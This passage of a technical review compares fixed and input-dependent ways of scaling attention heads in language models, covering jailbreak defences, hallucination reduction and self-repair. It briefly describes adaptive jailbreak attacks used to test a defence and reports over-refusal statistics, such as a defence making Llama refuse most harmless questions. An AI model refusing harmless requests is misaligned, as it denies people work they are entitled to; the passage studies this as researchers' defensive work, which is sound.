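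A comparison of fixed and input-dependent coefficients is fairer when both are trained on the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, as they were in the study by Obidov and colleagues.

A training set without cases to leave alone is one of four causes of failure, and each calls for a different test and remedy.

| Cause | How to test for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| No cases to leave alone in the training data | Refit the same coefficients with harmless prompts included | Better training data |
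| No separable signal in the heads | Train a classifier on the heads' outputs and try it on new prompts | Other heads or another method |
| Heads with several functions | Delete the heads and measure unrelated abilities | Editing single channels, or varying the coefficient with the input |
| Compensation by later layers | Compare the head's direct contribution with the change in the final output | A stronger edit, or editing the compensating parts too |

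The only clear reason to prefer input-dependent coefficients is that some heads have several functions. However, a coefficient computed from those heads' outputs can distinguish between inputs that need different treatment only if the outputs differ in a way that reflects that need.

### No separable signal in the heads

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to change two dispositions in Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.3 billion effective parameters) and Qwen3.5-0.8B by damping attention heads. The dispositions were humility, meaning that the model hedges when it should, and a tendency to check its own answers. The models answered questions about cooking, and a larger language model graded the replies.

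Sadasivan chose heads by comparing activations at the last token of replies marked correct and wrong. Four of the five variants ranked heads by the difference in average activation norm between the two groups, then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a number below 1.

| Model | Disposition | Effect on disposition | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Humility | None | 7 points worse |
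| Gemma 4 E2B | Self-checking | Wrong direction | None |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Humility | No steady trend as damping increased | Fell, then recovered |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, new random seed | Humility | Wrong direction | Worse |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, heads ranked by direction | Humility | No usable direction found | Not measured |

The first Qwen run's apparent success disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the run with another random seed. The last variant produced no damping result, so the evidence against damping comes from four runs.

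That last variant did produce an odd statistic. Sadasivan drew a line from one group's average activation to the other's, projected every reply onto it, and computed Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\text{standard deviation within groups}}.$$

On the top heads, $d$ was above 1.3, which is normally a large effect. But the two average activations were almost parallel, with cosines between 0.96 and 0.998.

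A head's average outputs for two groups can have a cosine near 1 and still give a large $d$. Suppose the averages are (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5). Their cosine is 0.995 because they share the large first number. The second numbers differ by only 1, but if individual replies vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.75, $d$ is 1.33. According to Sadasivan, the spread along the small direction was tiny, which inflated $d$.

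Sadasivan also concludes that no linear rule could separate the groups, but that does not follow from their averages being nearly parallel. In the example, checking whether the second number is positive would sort about 75% of replies correctly, assuming the values follow a normal distribution.

A better reason to distrust the statistic is that the same replies supplied both the direction and the value of $d$. With $n$ replies per group and $D$ independent, equally variable channels, pure noise gives roughly

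$$d\approx\sqrt{2D/n}.$$

With 128 channels and 50 replies per group, noise alone would give a $d$ of about 2.3 if the channels were independent. Real channels are correlated, which lowers this value, but noise could still explain a $d$ of 1.3. Measuring $d$ on new replies would show whether it does.

In another experiment, Sadasivan did use new prompts, with a linear classifier to predict from Gemma's final-layer activations whether the grader would approve of a reply's hedging. The classifier's AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.60 in cross-validation on the original prompts and 0.52 on 193 new ones. This is better evidence that the signal was missing, although a nonlinear classifier or activations from a different token might have revealed it.

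Even if the difference in the heads were real, damping would be a poor way to use it. Halving the outputs in the example gives (5, 0.25) and (5, −0.25). This removes 5 units from the component the groups share in each output, but changes the component that separates them by only 0.25. That could explain why damping harmed the content in some runs without making the model humbler. The experiments covered only small models and one subject, and did not include amplification, so they don't rule out better results elsewhere.

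### Heads with several functions, and a fixed mask that did little harm

A head may carry the right signal and still be a bad target because the model also uses it for something else. Deleting the 11 past-tense heads from Llama lowered its MMLU score by 3 points. Deletion involves no training, so one-sided training data cannot explain this loss. When Park and colleagues deleted the corresponding heads from the other three models, scores fell by at most 0.7 points.

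The past-tense heads are also only loosely related to tense. Park and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the heads' outputs, and even the best classifier distinguished past from present only 76.6% of the time. One of the 11 heads, in the model's first layer, is also in the circuit for GCG attacks. It was the only one still in the past-tense circuit after ASGuard's fine-tuning, and Park and colleagues suspect it has a general role in starting refusals.

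It is nevertheless possible to switch off some heads on every input without much loss. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, did this to reduce confident errors on multiple-choice questions. Their method, CoCHI, works as follows:

1. Sort the model's answers into four groups, according to whether they are right and whether the model gave them a probability of at least 0.5. Keep up to ten answers from each group.
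2. For each group, fit a gate to every head with the method of Nam and colleagues, using the model's own answers as the target text.
3. Collect the heads that support confident wrong answers, and add those that do not support confident right ones.
4. Rank these heads by the size of their gates and set the outputs of the top $k$ to zero for all inputs.

Ren and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 20 and rejected any that lowered accuracy by more than 1%. They chose 10 heads for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 each for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

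Step 3 departs from the scheme of Nam and colleagues, who call a head irrelevant if its gate opens when pushed up and closes when pushed down. Ren and colleagues call such a head "interfering". The mask may therefore include heads that are merely redundant for the answers in question, which would help explain why removing them does so little harm.

The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, the gap is 0.10. The main baseline was temperature scaling, which divides all the answer scores by one fitted number. This never changes which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same as the unedited model's. The table gives the results for Llama.

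| Test | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, masked | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60% | 61% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 58% | 58% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 68% | 67% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 74% | 73% | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| SciQ (science) | 88% | 90% | 0.035 | 0.033 |

The mask barely changed accuracy and gave slightly better calibration than temperature scaling. Its calibration error was 0.002 to 0.025 lower across these five tests for both Llama and Gemma. Fitting the mask took 70 seconds on a GPU, while temperature scaling took half a second without one, but neither slows the model noticeably afterwards. Inference-time intervention, which adds fixed vectors to heads, did much worse in the same comparison, cutting Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA from 58% to 37%.

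The mask lowered confidence on high-confidence mistakes and raised it on low-confidence right answers. A single temperature cannot do both, since it moves every answer's confidence in the same direction. But almost any small disturbance would tend to move unusually high or low confidence towards the middle, so these changes may not show that a fixed edit had usefully different effects on different inputs. The improvement was also larger for the low-confidence right answers than for the high-confidence mistakes that the mask was designed to correct.

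Masking ten random heads would show whether the choice of heads mattered, but the reported controls do not clearly include this test. When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that support confident errors, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A random mask of equal size gave 21%. Switching off ten random heads out of 1,024 would be unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the random mask was presumably matched to one of the larger masks.

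The result is still evidence that constant edits need not have serious side effects. In CoCHI, unlike in ASGuard's training data, half the examples were questions the model already answered correctly, and the search rejected masks that noticeably reduced accuracy. However, all the tests were multiple-choice, so they could have missed damage to longer answers.

### Later layers that compensate

An edit can also fail because later parts of the model offset it, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

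Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on general text. They measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output with one from unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this effect, called self-repair, in many late-layer heads across several model families. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A constant coefficient could therefore have quite different net effects even on tokens where the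 head writes the same vector.

Some of this self-repair happens automatically in the model's final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect.

When some heads are removed, others can compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2-small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads normally contribute much of the model's preference for the correct name, here "Mary". Removing all three lowered that preference only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

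Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring how much removing each head changes the output, once with the main heads present and once without them. They then rank heads by the increase. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Choosing heads without removing any can therefore miss those that will undo the edit. However, in twelve tests on other prompts and mechanisms, the ranking's average correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

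Do backups switch on when something breaks, or do they push against the main signal all the time? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two feed-forward neurons in each that carried about half of the signal. They then moved those neurons' activations gradually between their values on a true statement and on a matching false one. Let $a$ be the activation on the current statement and $a'$ the activation on its counterpart, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta=a'-a$. Setting the activation to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

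$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the true–false difference, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

Of 81 later components, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose. Fifty-two of these were counterweights, which oppose the main signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ±0.5 to within about 9% of each component's range. These gradual changes look more like opposition that is always present than a response triggered by the edit. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures come from different edits and tasks. In particular, swapping in the value from a matching statement need not reduce the residual stream's norm as deletion does.

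The formula also shows that a constant coefficient does not give a constant dose. Substituting $v=ca$ gives

$$\lambda = c+(1-c)\frac{2m}{\Delta}.$$

The dose equals the coefficient only if $m$ is zero, meaning the activations on the two statements are equal and opposite. Suppose instead that a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Halving it gives 2.5 and 1.5, both below the original value for "false". The halving was intended to weaken the distinction between true and false, but it also pushes both statements towards "false". Damping a head that writes more on harmless requests than on harmful ones could cause over-refusal in the same way.

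If counterweights respond to changes in head coefficients as they did to changes in these neurons, halving a head's output would cause about half as much compensation as deleting the head. The counterweights would also oppose amplification more strongly as the coefficient increased, which would fit the small gains Floro and Benedetto saw at coefficients of 2 and 3. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested no doses above 1 and studied only one-word answers.

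Compensation by later layers is a bigger problem for coefficients set by hand or by formula than for trained ones. Training uses the error at the model's output, which includes the later layers' response, so gradient descent can strengthen an edit that those layers partly cancel. But the coefficients are fitted only to the training prompts, and later layers may compensate by a different amount on others.

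## Coefficients that depend on the input

An input-dependent coefficient is a multiplier that a small extra computation sets from the model's activations while the model processes a prompt. It therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and usually from token to token.

A general edit to the output $z_h$ of head $h$ on input $x$ shows what can vary:

$$z_h' = z_h + s_h(x)\,k_h(x)\,v_h(x).$$

The switch $s_h$ is 0 or 1, $k_h$ is a strength and $v_h$ is a direction. The input can determine whether an edit intervenes at all (whether any switch is on), at which heads (which switches are on), how strongly, and in which direction. Re-weighting sets $v_h(x)=z_h$, so the coefficient is $c_h(x)=1+s_h(x)\,k_h(x)$ and only the other three remain to be chosen.

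DynScalar, from Stoehr and colleagues, and AttentionSwitch, from Obidov and colleagues, are multiplying methods mentioned earlier. Two other multiplying methods, *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and causal route gating (CRG), reduce errors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. CRG comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Among methods that add vectors, *IDEEA* works on attention heads, while conditional activation steering (CAST), *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) and *Where to Steer* (W2S; Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) work on whole layers.

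| Method | Whether | How strongly | Direction | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynScalar | always | varies | own output | fixed |
| AttentionSwitch | always | varies | own output | fixed |
| VIB-Probe | varies | varies | own output | varies |
| CRG | always | varies | part of own output | varies |
| CAST | varies | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| DSAS | always | varies | fixed | fixed |
| IDEEA | always | fixed | varies | fixed |
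| W2S | always | fixed | fixed | varies |

The table's columns overlap slightly, because a strength close to zero is effectively the same as not intervening. The table shows DSAS and W2S in their simplest form, but both can also work with steering methods whose direction varies.

### DynScalar: a probe that sets the strength

DynScalar keeps the coefficient $1+\beta\alpha$ from the fixed version, with $\beta$ as the switch between right and wrong answers, but computes $\alpha$ from the activation instead of learning it for each token position:

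$$\alpha = g^\top\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} = \lVert g\rVert\cos(g,h).$$

Here $h$ is the output of an attention or feed-forward block at one token, and $g$ is a learned vector of the same size. Each block has its own $g$ and uses it at every token position. GPT2-Small has 24 such blocks, each with an output of 768 numbers, so DynScalar learns 24 × 768 = 18,432 numbers.

Like a linear probe, DynScalar takes the dot product of an activation with a learned vector, but it uses the score to set the output's coefficient rather than to decide whether some feature is present. Suppose $g$ has length 2 and $\beta=1$. An output pointing along $g$ gets $\alpha=2$ and a coefficient of 3. A perpendicular output keeps its coefficient of 1, and one pointing the opposite way gets −1, which reverses it. With $\beta=-1$, the output along $g$ gets −1 and the opposite one gets 3.

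Dividing by $\lVert h\rVert$ makes the coefficient depend only on the direction of the block's output. If the outputs on two prompts point in the same direction but differ in length, DynScalar multiplies both by the same number.

Stoehr and colleagues found that the learned vectors picked out the token with the correct answer even when its position in the prompt changed. Training and testing on the same task worked best, and training on a mixture of tasks also worked fairly well. A version for single heads instead of whole blocks would need only 64 numbers per head in GPT2-Small, but it would compute each coefficient from less information.

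### AttentionSwitch: a multiplier from the head's query

AttentionSwitch does work on single heads. For head $h$ at token $t$, the multiplier is

$$c_{ht}=\exp\left[\lambda\tanh\left(\frac{\tilde q_{ht}^{\top}w_h}{\sqrt{d_h}}+b_h\right)\right].$$

The vector $\tilde q_{ht}$ is the head's query at that token, divided by the root mean square of its entries, and $d_h$ is the number of entries. The vector $w_h$ and the number $b_h$ are learned, so each head has $d_h+1$ parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B that is 129, one more than a fixed channel-wise scaling of the same head. Scaling a fifth of that model's heads takes about 26,000 parameters.

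The expression inside the tanh is a probe score. The tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and the exponential turns the result into a positive multiplier. Obidov and colleagues set $\lambda=\log 5$, so the multiplier is 5 raised to the power of the tanh and stays between 0.2 and 5. A score of zero leaves the head unchanged, and opposite scores give reciprocal multipliers, such as 2 and 0.5.

The coefficient depends on the head's query, which the head computes from the residual stream at the current token before it gathers anything from earlier tokens. Two prompts can therefore produce different queries, and so different coefficients, even when the head's output is the same on both. A fixed coefficient would scale that output identically for both prompts.

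Suppose a head has a four-entry query and contributes the same vector $u$, which pushes towards refusal, whether the question is about killing a frozen computer process or killing a person. Let $w_h=(0,0,-1,-1)$ and $b_h=1$.

| Question | Normalised query | Score | Multiplier | Change to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a process | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −2/2 + 1 = 0 | 1 | none |
| Killing a person | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2/2 + 1 = 2 | 4.72 | 3.72 $u$ |

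A fixed coefficient of 4.72 would add 3.72 $u$ in both cases and make the model more likely to refuse the harmless question.

Real queries are unlikely to separate this neatly. Training shaped $W_Q$ to match tokens with one another, not to flag harmful requests, and the gate cannot use any information that $W_Q$ discards. The query at a token also depends only on the text up to that token. If a prompt turns harmful in its last sentence, the multipliers for the earlier sentences are the same as in a harmless prompt with the same beginning.

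### What AttentionSwitch learns from

The smaller training set has 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and the larger one has 60 of each. The harmful prompts are split equally between plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, and GCG attacks. The target is a refusal in the style the undefended model already uses for each harmful prompt, and the undefended model's own reply for each harmless one. Training maximises the average log-probability of the target tokens.

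Unlike in ASGuard's training, multipliers that made the model refuse everything would do badly on half the examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples shows that balanced data alone is not enough. Averaged over five models, fully fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of attacks, close to the 96.6% with AttentionSwitch. But they helpfully answered only 24.6% of harmless requests, compared with 67.6% with LoRA and 97.7% with AttentionSwitch. AttentionSwitch also did not change the average MMLU score (57.7). When data is this scarce, changing the strength of existing heads evidently does less damage than changing weights, much as Oikarinen and colleagues found with fixed coefficients.

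The harmless training prompts are everyday instructions, and few of them sound dangerous. On a test of harmless questions that do sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football, the undefended models refused 8.6% on average. The defended models refused 10.1% after training on 30 examples and 13.0% after training on 120. More data of the same kind increased over-refusal, so including some harmless questions that sound dangerous in the training set would probably help.

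### Why scaling only the prompt changes the reply

AttentionSwitch scales heads while the model processes the prompt and stops when the model starts generating text. The effect persists because the model stores the prompt's keys and values in the key–value cache to avoid recomputing them, and each new token attends to the stored ones.

Scaling a head in layer 10 at a prompt token changes the residual stream at that token. Layers 11 and above compute their keys and values from the changed stream and store them. Every token of the reply then attends to these keys and values, even though the heads are not scaled at the reply tokens.

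The scaling also affects the reply more directly, because the model predicts the reply's first token from the last position of the prompt, where the scaling still applies. A head in the final layer can affect the reply only in this way, since there is no later layer to store its effect. The influence may still be large, because a reply that begins with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal.

Because AttentionSwitch stops at the end of the prompt, it adds little to generation time, which averaged 202 milliseconds per sample, compared with 197 for the undefended models. But its multipliers can't depend on the reply, so the method can't adjust if a harmless-looking prompt leads the model to write something harmful halfway through.

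An attacker can also try to write prompts that produce the wrong multipliers. Obidov and colleagues tested this with two adaptive attacks. One optimises a string of characters directly against the defended model. In the other, a second language model keeps rewording the request in response to the defended model's replies. Across the five models, the rejection rate averaged 85.2% with the defence and 59.2% without one. The lowest rate with the defence was 71.5%, for DeepSeek-7B against the optimised strings. All the harmful training prompts in this experiment were plain requests, so training on some jailbreaks might have made the defence stronger.

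### VIB-Probe: scaling down heads when the risk is high

AttentionSwitch settles which heads to scale during training. VIB-Probe chooses them afresh for each token, and only if it detects a problem. The problem is hallucination, which in a vision-language model usually means describing something that is not in the picture. At each token the method proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the outputs of all the attention heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 heads with 128 channels each, this gives 131,072 numbers.
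2. Feed them to a small trained network, which compresses them to 256 numbers and computes a risk score $s$.
3. If $s$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, sample the next token as usual.
4. Otherwise, find the gradient $g_h$ of the risk score with respect to each head's output, and compute $g_h\cdot z_h$. This is the rate at which the risk score changes with the head's coefficient.
5. Take the $K$ heads for which this rate is largest in absolute value, and give them the coefficients

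$$c_h = 1-\lambda\max(0,\;g_h\cdot z_h).$$

6. Run the step again with the scaled heads and sample a new token.

The top $K$ heads can include some that lower the risk score. The $\max$ keeps their coefficients at 1, so the method may scale fewer than $K$ heads. The formula allows a coefficient to become negative if $\lambda$ is large.

Compression in step 2 guards against overfitting, since 131,072 inputs contain many accidental patterns. The training loss combines the classification error with a Kullback–Leibler penalty that pushes the 256 numbers towards random noise, so the network keeps only information that improves its predictions. Removing this penalty lowered the area under the precision–recall curve (times 100) from 82.4 to 71.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions with errors marked by experts.

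For small changes, the new coefficients alter the risk score by about

$$\Delta s\approx\sum_h (c_h-1)\,g_h\cdot z_h=-\lambda\sum_h\max(0,\;g_h\cdot z_h)^2,$$

where the sum covers the chosen heads. The score therefore falls almost by construction. This doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations, because the gradient passes only through the detector and not through the rest of the language model. It identifies the heads on which the detector's score depends. Zhang and colleagues describe those heads as having a strong causal influence on hallucination, which only the model's actual output can confirm.

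On 500 photographs, steering reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 59.3% to 44.9%. PAI, an existing method that strengthens attention to the image, reduced it to 46.7%, so most of this gain does not require a detector. In a newer LLaVA model, the share fell from 40.7% to 32.1%, compared with 35.3% for PAI. A model can lower this share by writing shorter or vaguer captions, and the comparison does not include how many of the real objects the captions mentioned.

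The detector's errors limit the method. On image captions, its AUC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was only 0.75, so any threshold will miss some hallucinations or trigger many needless edits. The detector was also trained on the last token of each sentence or marked passage, but the correction step applies it to every token.

### Scaling only part of a head

Scaling down a whole head weakens whatever it took from the image along with whatever it took from the text. CRG separates the two. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it splits exactly into a sum over image tokens and a sum over text tokens:

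$$z_h'=z_h^{\text{image}}+c_h\,z_h^{\text{text}}.$$

Floro and Benedetto scaled one part of a head's output similarly, but by a constant. Cheng and colleagues recompute $c_h$ at every token. They take the gradient of the current token's log-probability with respect to the head's output and multiply it by the text part and the image part of that output, which estimates whether each part raises or lowers the log-probability. CRG leaves a head unchanged if both parts have the same effect. Among the heads where the effects conflict, it selects those in which the text has the most influence relative to the image. It sets $c_h$ between 0 and 0.5 if the text raises the log-probability and the image lowers it, and between 0.5 and 1 if the reverse is true.

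On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CRG reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 34.2%. The captions still mentioned 77.8% of the objects present, compared with 77.3% before, so the model did not improve by saying less. CRG more than doubled the time per token, from 61 to 139 milliseconds, because it needs a gradient through the language model at every step.

The explanation behind the method has weaker support than the method itself. Cheng and colleagues regard the case where text supports a token and the image opposes it as the hallmark of hallucination. Editing only the heads with this conflict left 34.7% of captions faulty, and editing only those with the opposite conflict left 35.2%. Either half alone gives nearly the full benefit, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from weakening the influence of text in general. Damping the text part of randomly chosen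 heads would test this.

### The same ideas in additive steering

CAST makes the simplest decision, whether to steer. Gadgil and colleagues write its rule as

$$r'=r+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[x\in\mathcal{C}]\,v,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[x\in\mathcal{C}]$ is 1 if the input meets a condition and 0 otherwise. To check the condition, CAST compares the model's activations with a stored direction and tests whether the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. In experiments by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, CAST cut toxic completions from 29.4% to 11.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 18.5% to 14.1% in Gemma-2-2B.

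A hard threshold treats an input just below it completely differently from one just above. DSAS replaces the switch with a probability. Given any steering method $T$ that turns an activation $t$ into $T(t)$, it computes

$$t'=(1-p(t))\,t+p(t)\,T(t),$$

where $p(t)$ comes from a logistic classifier. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train one classifier per layer to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. The classifier learns from the average activation of each sentence, because nobody has labelled the individual tokens, and DSAS then applies it to tokens one at a time.

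The comparison used each method's strongest setting that kept the loss of general ability within fixed limits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 25.5% of completions were toxic without steering, 13.7% with a plain steering vector and 8.6% with the same vector under DSAS. DSAS leaves harmless tokens almost unchanged, so it can steer toxic ones more strongly within those limits. If its classifier learns nothing and returns 0.5 for every token, DSAS reduces to ordinary steering at half strength.

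The DSAS rule carries over directly to re-weighting. If $T$ multiplies a head's output by a constant $c$, then

$$z_h'=\big[1+p\,(c-1)\big]z_h.$$

With $c=0.2$, a token gets a coefficient of 0.92 if the classifier gives it a 10% probability of being toxic, and 0.28 if that probability is 90%. Anyone with a good fixed coefficient could therefore make it input-dependent by training a classifier, without refitting the coefficient. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not test this for single heads.

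### Choosing a direction or a layer for each input

IDEEA, from September 2026, varies the steering direction with the input instead of the strength. It builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), but gives each selected head several possible directions. IDEEA groups each head's activations into a few clusters, separately for good and bad examples, and pairs every bad cluster with a good one. Each pair defines a direction from the bad cluster's centre to the good one's, and the pairs are chosen to make these directions as similar to one another as possible. For a new input, one version of the method finds the cluster nearest to the head's current output and adds that cluster's direction.

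The other version, min-perp, picks from a short list the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the head's output. This brings IDEEA close to re-weighting, because adding a vector parallel to a head's output is the same as multiplying that output by a number. As written, the rule ignores sign, so a direction exactly opposite to the output also counts as a perfect match.

On TruthfulQA, min-perp raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by 34.2% on average over six unsteered models. The best competing method, SEA, which applies the same projections to every input, raised it by 17.4%. Much of that lead comes from Gemma-2-2B, whose score doubled from 0.279 to 0.572 with min-perp and fell slightly with SEA. Over the other five models, the average gains work out to about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA.

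ITI is a closer comparison because it selects heads in the same way and differs mainly in using one direction for every input. Min-perp beat ITI clearly on three models and by a smaller margin on a fourth, and scored slightly lower on the other two. The largest difference was on Llama-2-7B (0.785 against 0.509), where ITI often made the model give uninformative refusals. Choosing among several directions seems to help most when steering along the average direction produces unhelpful answers.

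W2S chooses which layer to steer for each prompt and leaves the steering method unchanged. For each training prompt, Gadgil and colleagues try every layer and record the one where steering works best. A small network then learns to predict that layer from an embedding of the prompt produced by a separate text model. They measure success by steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer as steering strength increases. With one vector per layer, W2S raised average steerability in Llama-2-7B from 1.26 at the best fixed layer to 1.50, a gain of 19%. The gain in Qwen-1.5-14B was 12%.

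Always using the best layer for each prompt would have given average gains of 55% and 86%. The choice of layer evidently matters a great deal, but the network can predict only part of the variation. Some of the rest may be unpredictable, since quirks of a prompt's wording can determine which of the 32 or 40 layers works best.

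## Fixed and input-dependent coefficients compared

An input-dependent coefficient can improve on a fixed one only if different inputs need different coefficients. A simplified model, which does not describe any real head, illustrates how large the improvement can be.

Suppose that each input $x$ has an ideal coefficient $c^*(x)$ for one head, and that using $c$ instead costs half the squared distance between them. The best constant is then the mean of the ideal values, and its average loss is half their variance:

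$$\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(c-c^*(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(c^*).$$

If the ideal coefficient is 0.2 for half of the inputs and 1.0 for the other half, the best constant is 0.6, which is off by 0.4 on every input and has a loss of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. A gate that outputs either 0.2 or 1.0 for each input has no loss when it is right and a loss of ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 when it is wrong, so its average loss is 0.32 times its error rate. The gate has a lower average loss than the constant only if it is wrong on fewer than 25% of inputs.

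That break-even rate depends on the mix of inputs. If a share $p$ needs one value and the rest need the other, the gate must be wrong on fewer than $p(1-p)$ of inputs. This limit is 9% when one input in ten needs the unusual value, and just under 1% when one in a hundred does. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a gate that looks accurate on a balanced test set may not be accurate enough in practice. However, the calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and helping with an attack could be far worse than refusing a harmless question.

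A gate that can also output values between 0.2 and 1.0 does better than an all-or-nothing gate, because it can move only part of the way towards either value when its signal is unreliable. With an error rate of $e$, its loss in the half-and-half example is $0.32\,e(1-e)$, which is below the constant's loss of 0.08 for any $e$ under 50%. At 25%, its loss is 0.06, while the all-or-nothing gate only ties with the constant. In general, the best gate that uses a signal $S$ reduces the constant's loss by $\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[c^*\mid S])$, half the variance in $c^*$ that the signal can predict. With enough training data, such a gate would never do worse than a constant, but with 30 examples it could, because it may fit accidental patterns.

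The model understates how well constants work, because small errors in a real coefficient often leave the reply unchanged. If a language model refuses harmful prompts at any coefficient above 1.5 and answers harmless ones at any coefficient below 2.5, a constant of 2 works for both. Only experiments can show how often such a value exists.

### One defence with fixed and varying coefficients

Obidov and colleagues ran the closest test on attention heads. They trained four versions of AttentionSwitch, their jailbreak defence. Two versions compute each coefficient from the head's query, and the other two learn a constant. Within each pair, one version selects the heads during training and the other uses heads selected beforehand. Each version scales 20% of the heads and is trained on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The table shows average percentages over five models.

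| Heads chosen | Coefficients | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| During training | Input-dependent | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |
| Beforehand | Input-dependent | 92.65 | 97.36 | 14.40 |
| During training | Fixed | 82.87 | 97.60 | 11.36 |
| Beforehand | Fixed | 80.78 | 97.32 | 10.96 |

When training chose the heads, making the coefficients depend on the input raised the rejection rate by 13.7 points, reducing the share of attacks that got through from 17.1% to 3.4%. The increase was 11.9 points when training did not choose the heads. The method of choosing heads changed the rejection rate by only 2 to 4 points.

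With balanced training data, the fixed versions missed attacks but refused few harmless questions, even those that sound dangerous (last column). ASGuard's constants made Llama refuse two thirds of the harmless questions in a different, harder test. This difference supports the view that one-sided training data caused much of ASGuard's over-refusal.

When the heads came from the separate selection step, input-dependent coefficients raised the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous to 14.4%, from 11.0% with fixed coefficients. Each average has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A gate on a poorly chosen head may have to rely on a query that contains little information about harm.

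The averages hide very large differences between models. The next table shows the share of attacks rejected (%) when training chose the heads.

| Model | Undefended | Fixed | Input-dependent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.47 | 98.11 | 99.57 | 1.46 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.82 | 96.22 | 99.86 | 3.64 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.83 | 90.07 | 99.76 | 9.69 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.70 | 73.66 | 92.10 | 18.44 |
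| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.22 | 56.26 | 91.58 | 35.32 |

On Llama, constants alone stopped 85% of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model, so a gate could add little. The remaining difference of 1.46 points is smaller than the error of the automatic judge, which disagreed with a human annotator on about 4% of replies to harmful prompts. On OpenChat, constants stopped only 23% of such attacks, while the gates stopped 85%.

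The difference between fixed and input-dependent coefficients grows steadily as the undefended model gets weaker. Under the simple model, this may be because a weaker model's ideal coefficients vary more between inputs. OpenChat complied with 57% of the harmful prompts, so many inputs needed a changed coefficient and many did not. Llama complied with only 13%, so its ideal coefficients would vary less.

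### Whether the gates win because they have more parameters

In Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed version learns about 200 coefficients, one for each selected head, while the gates have about 26,000 parameters. A gate can also produce a constant coefficient, so the gated version can fit the training prompts at least as well as the fixed version, even if the query carries no useful information.

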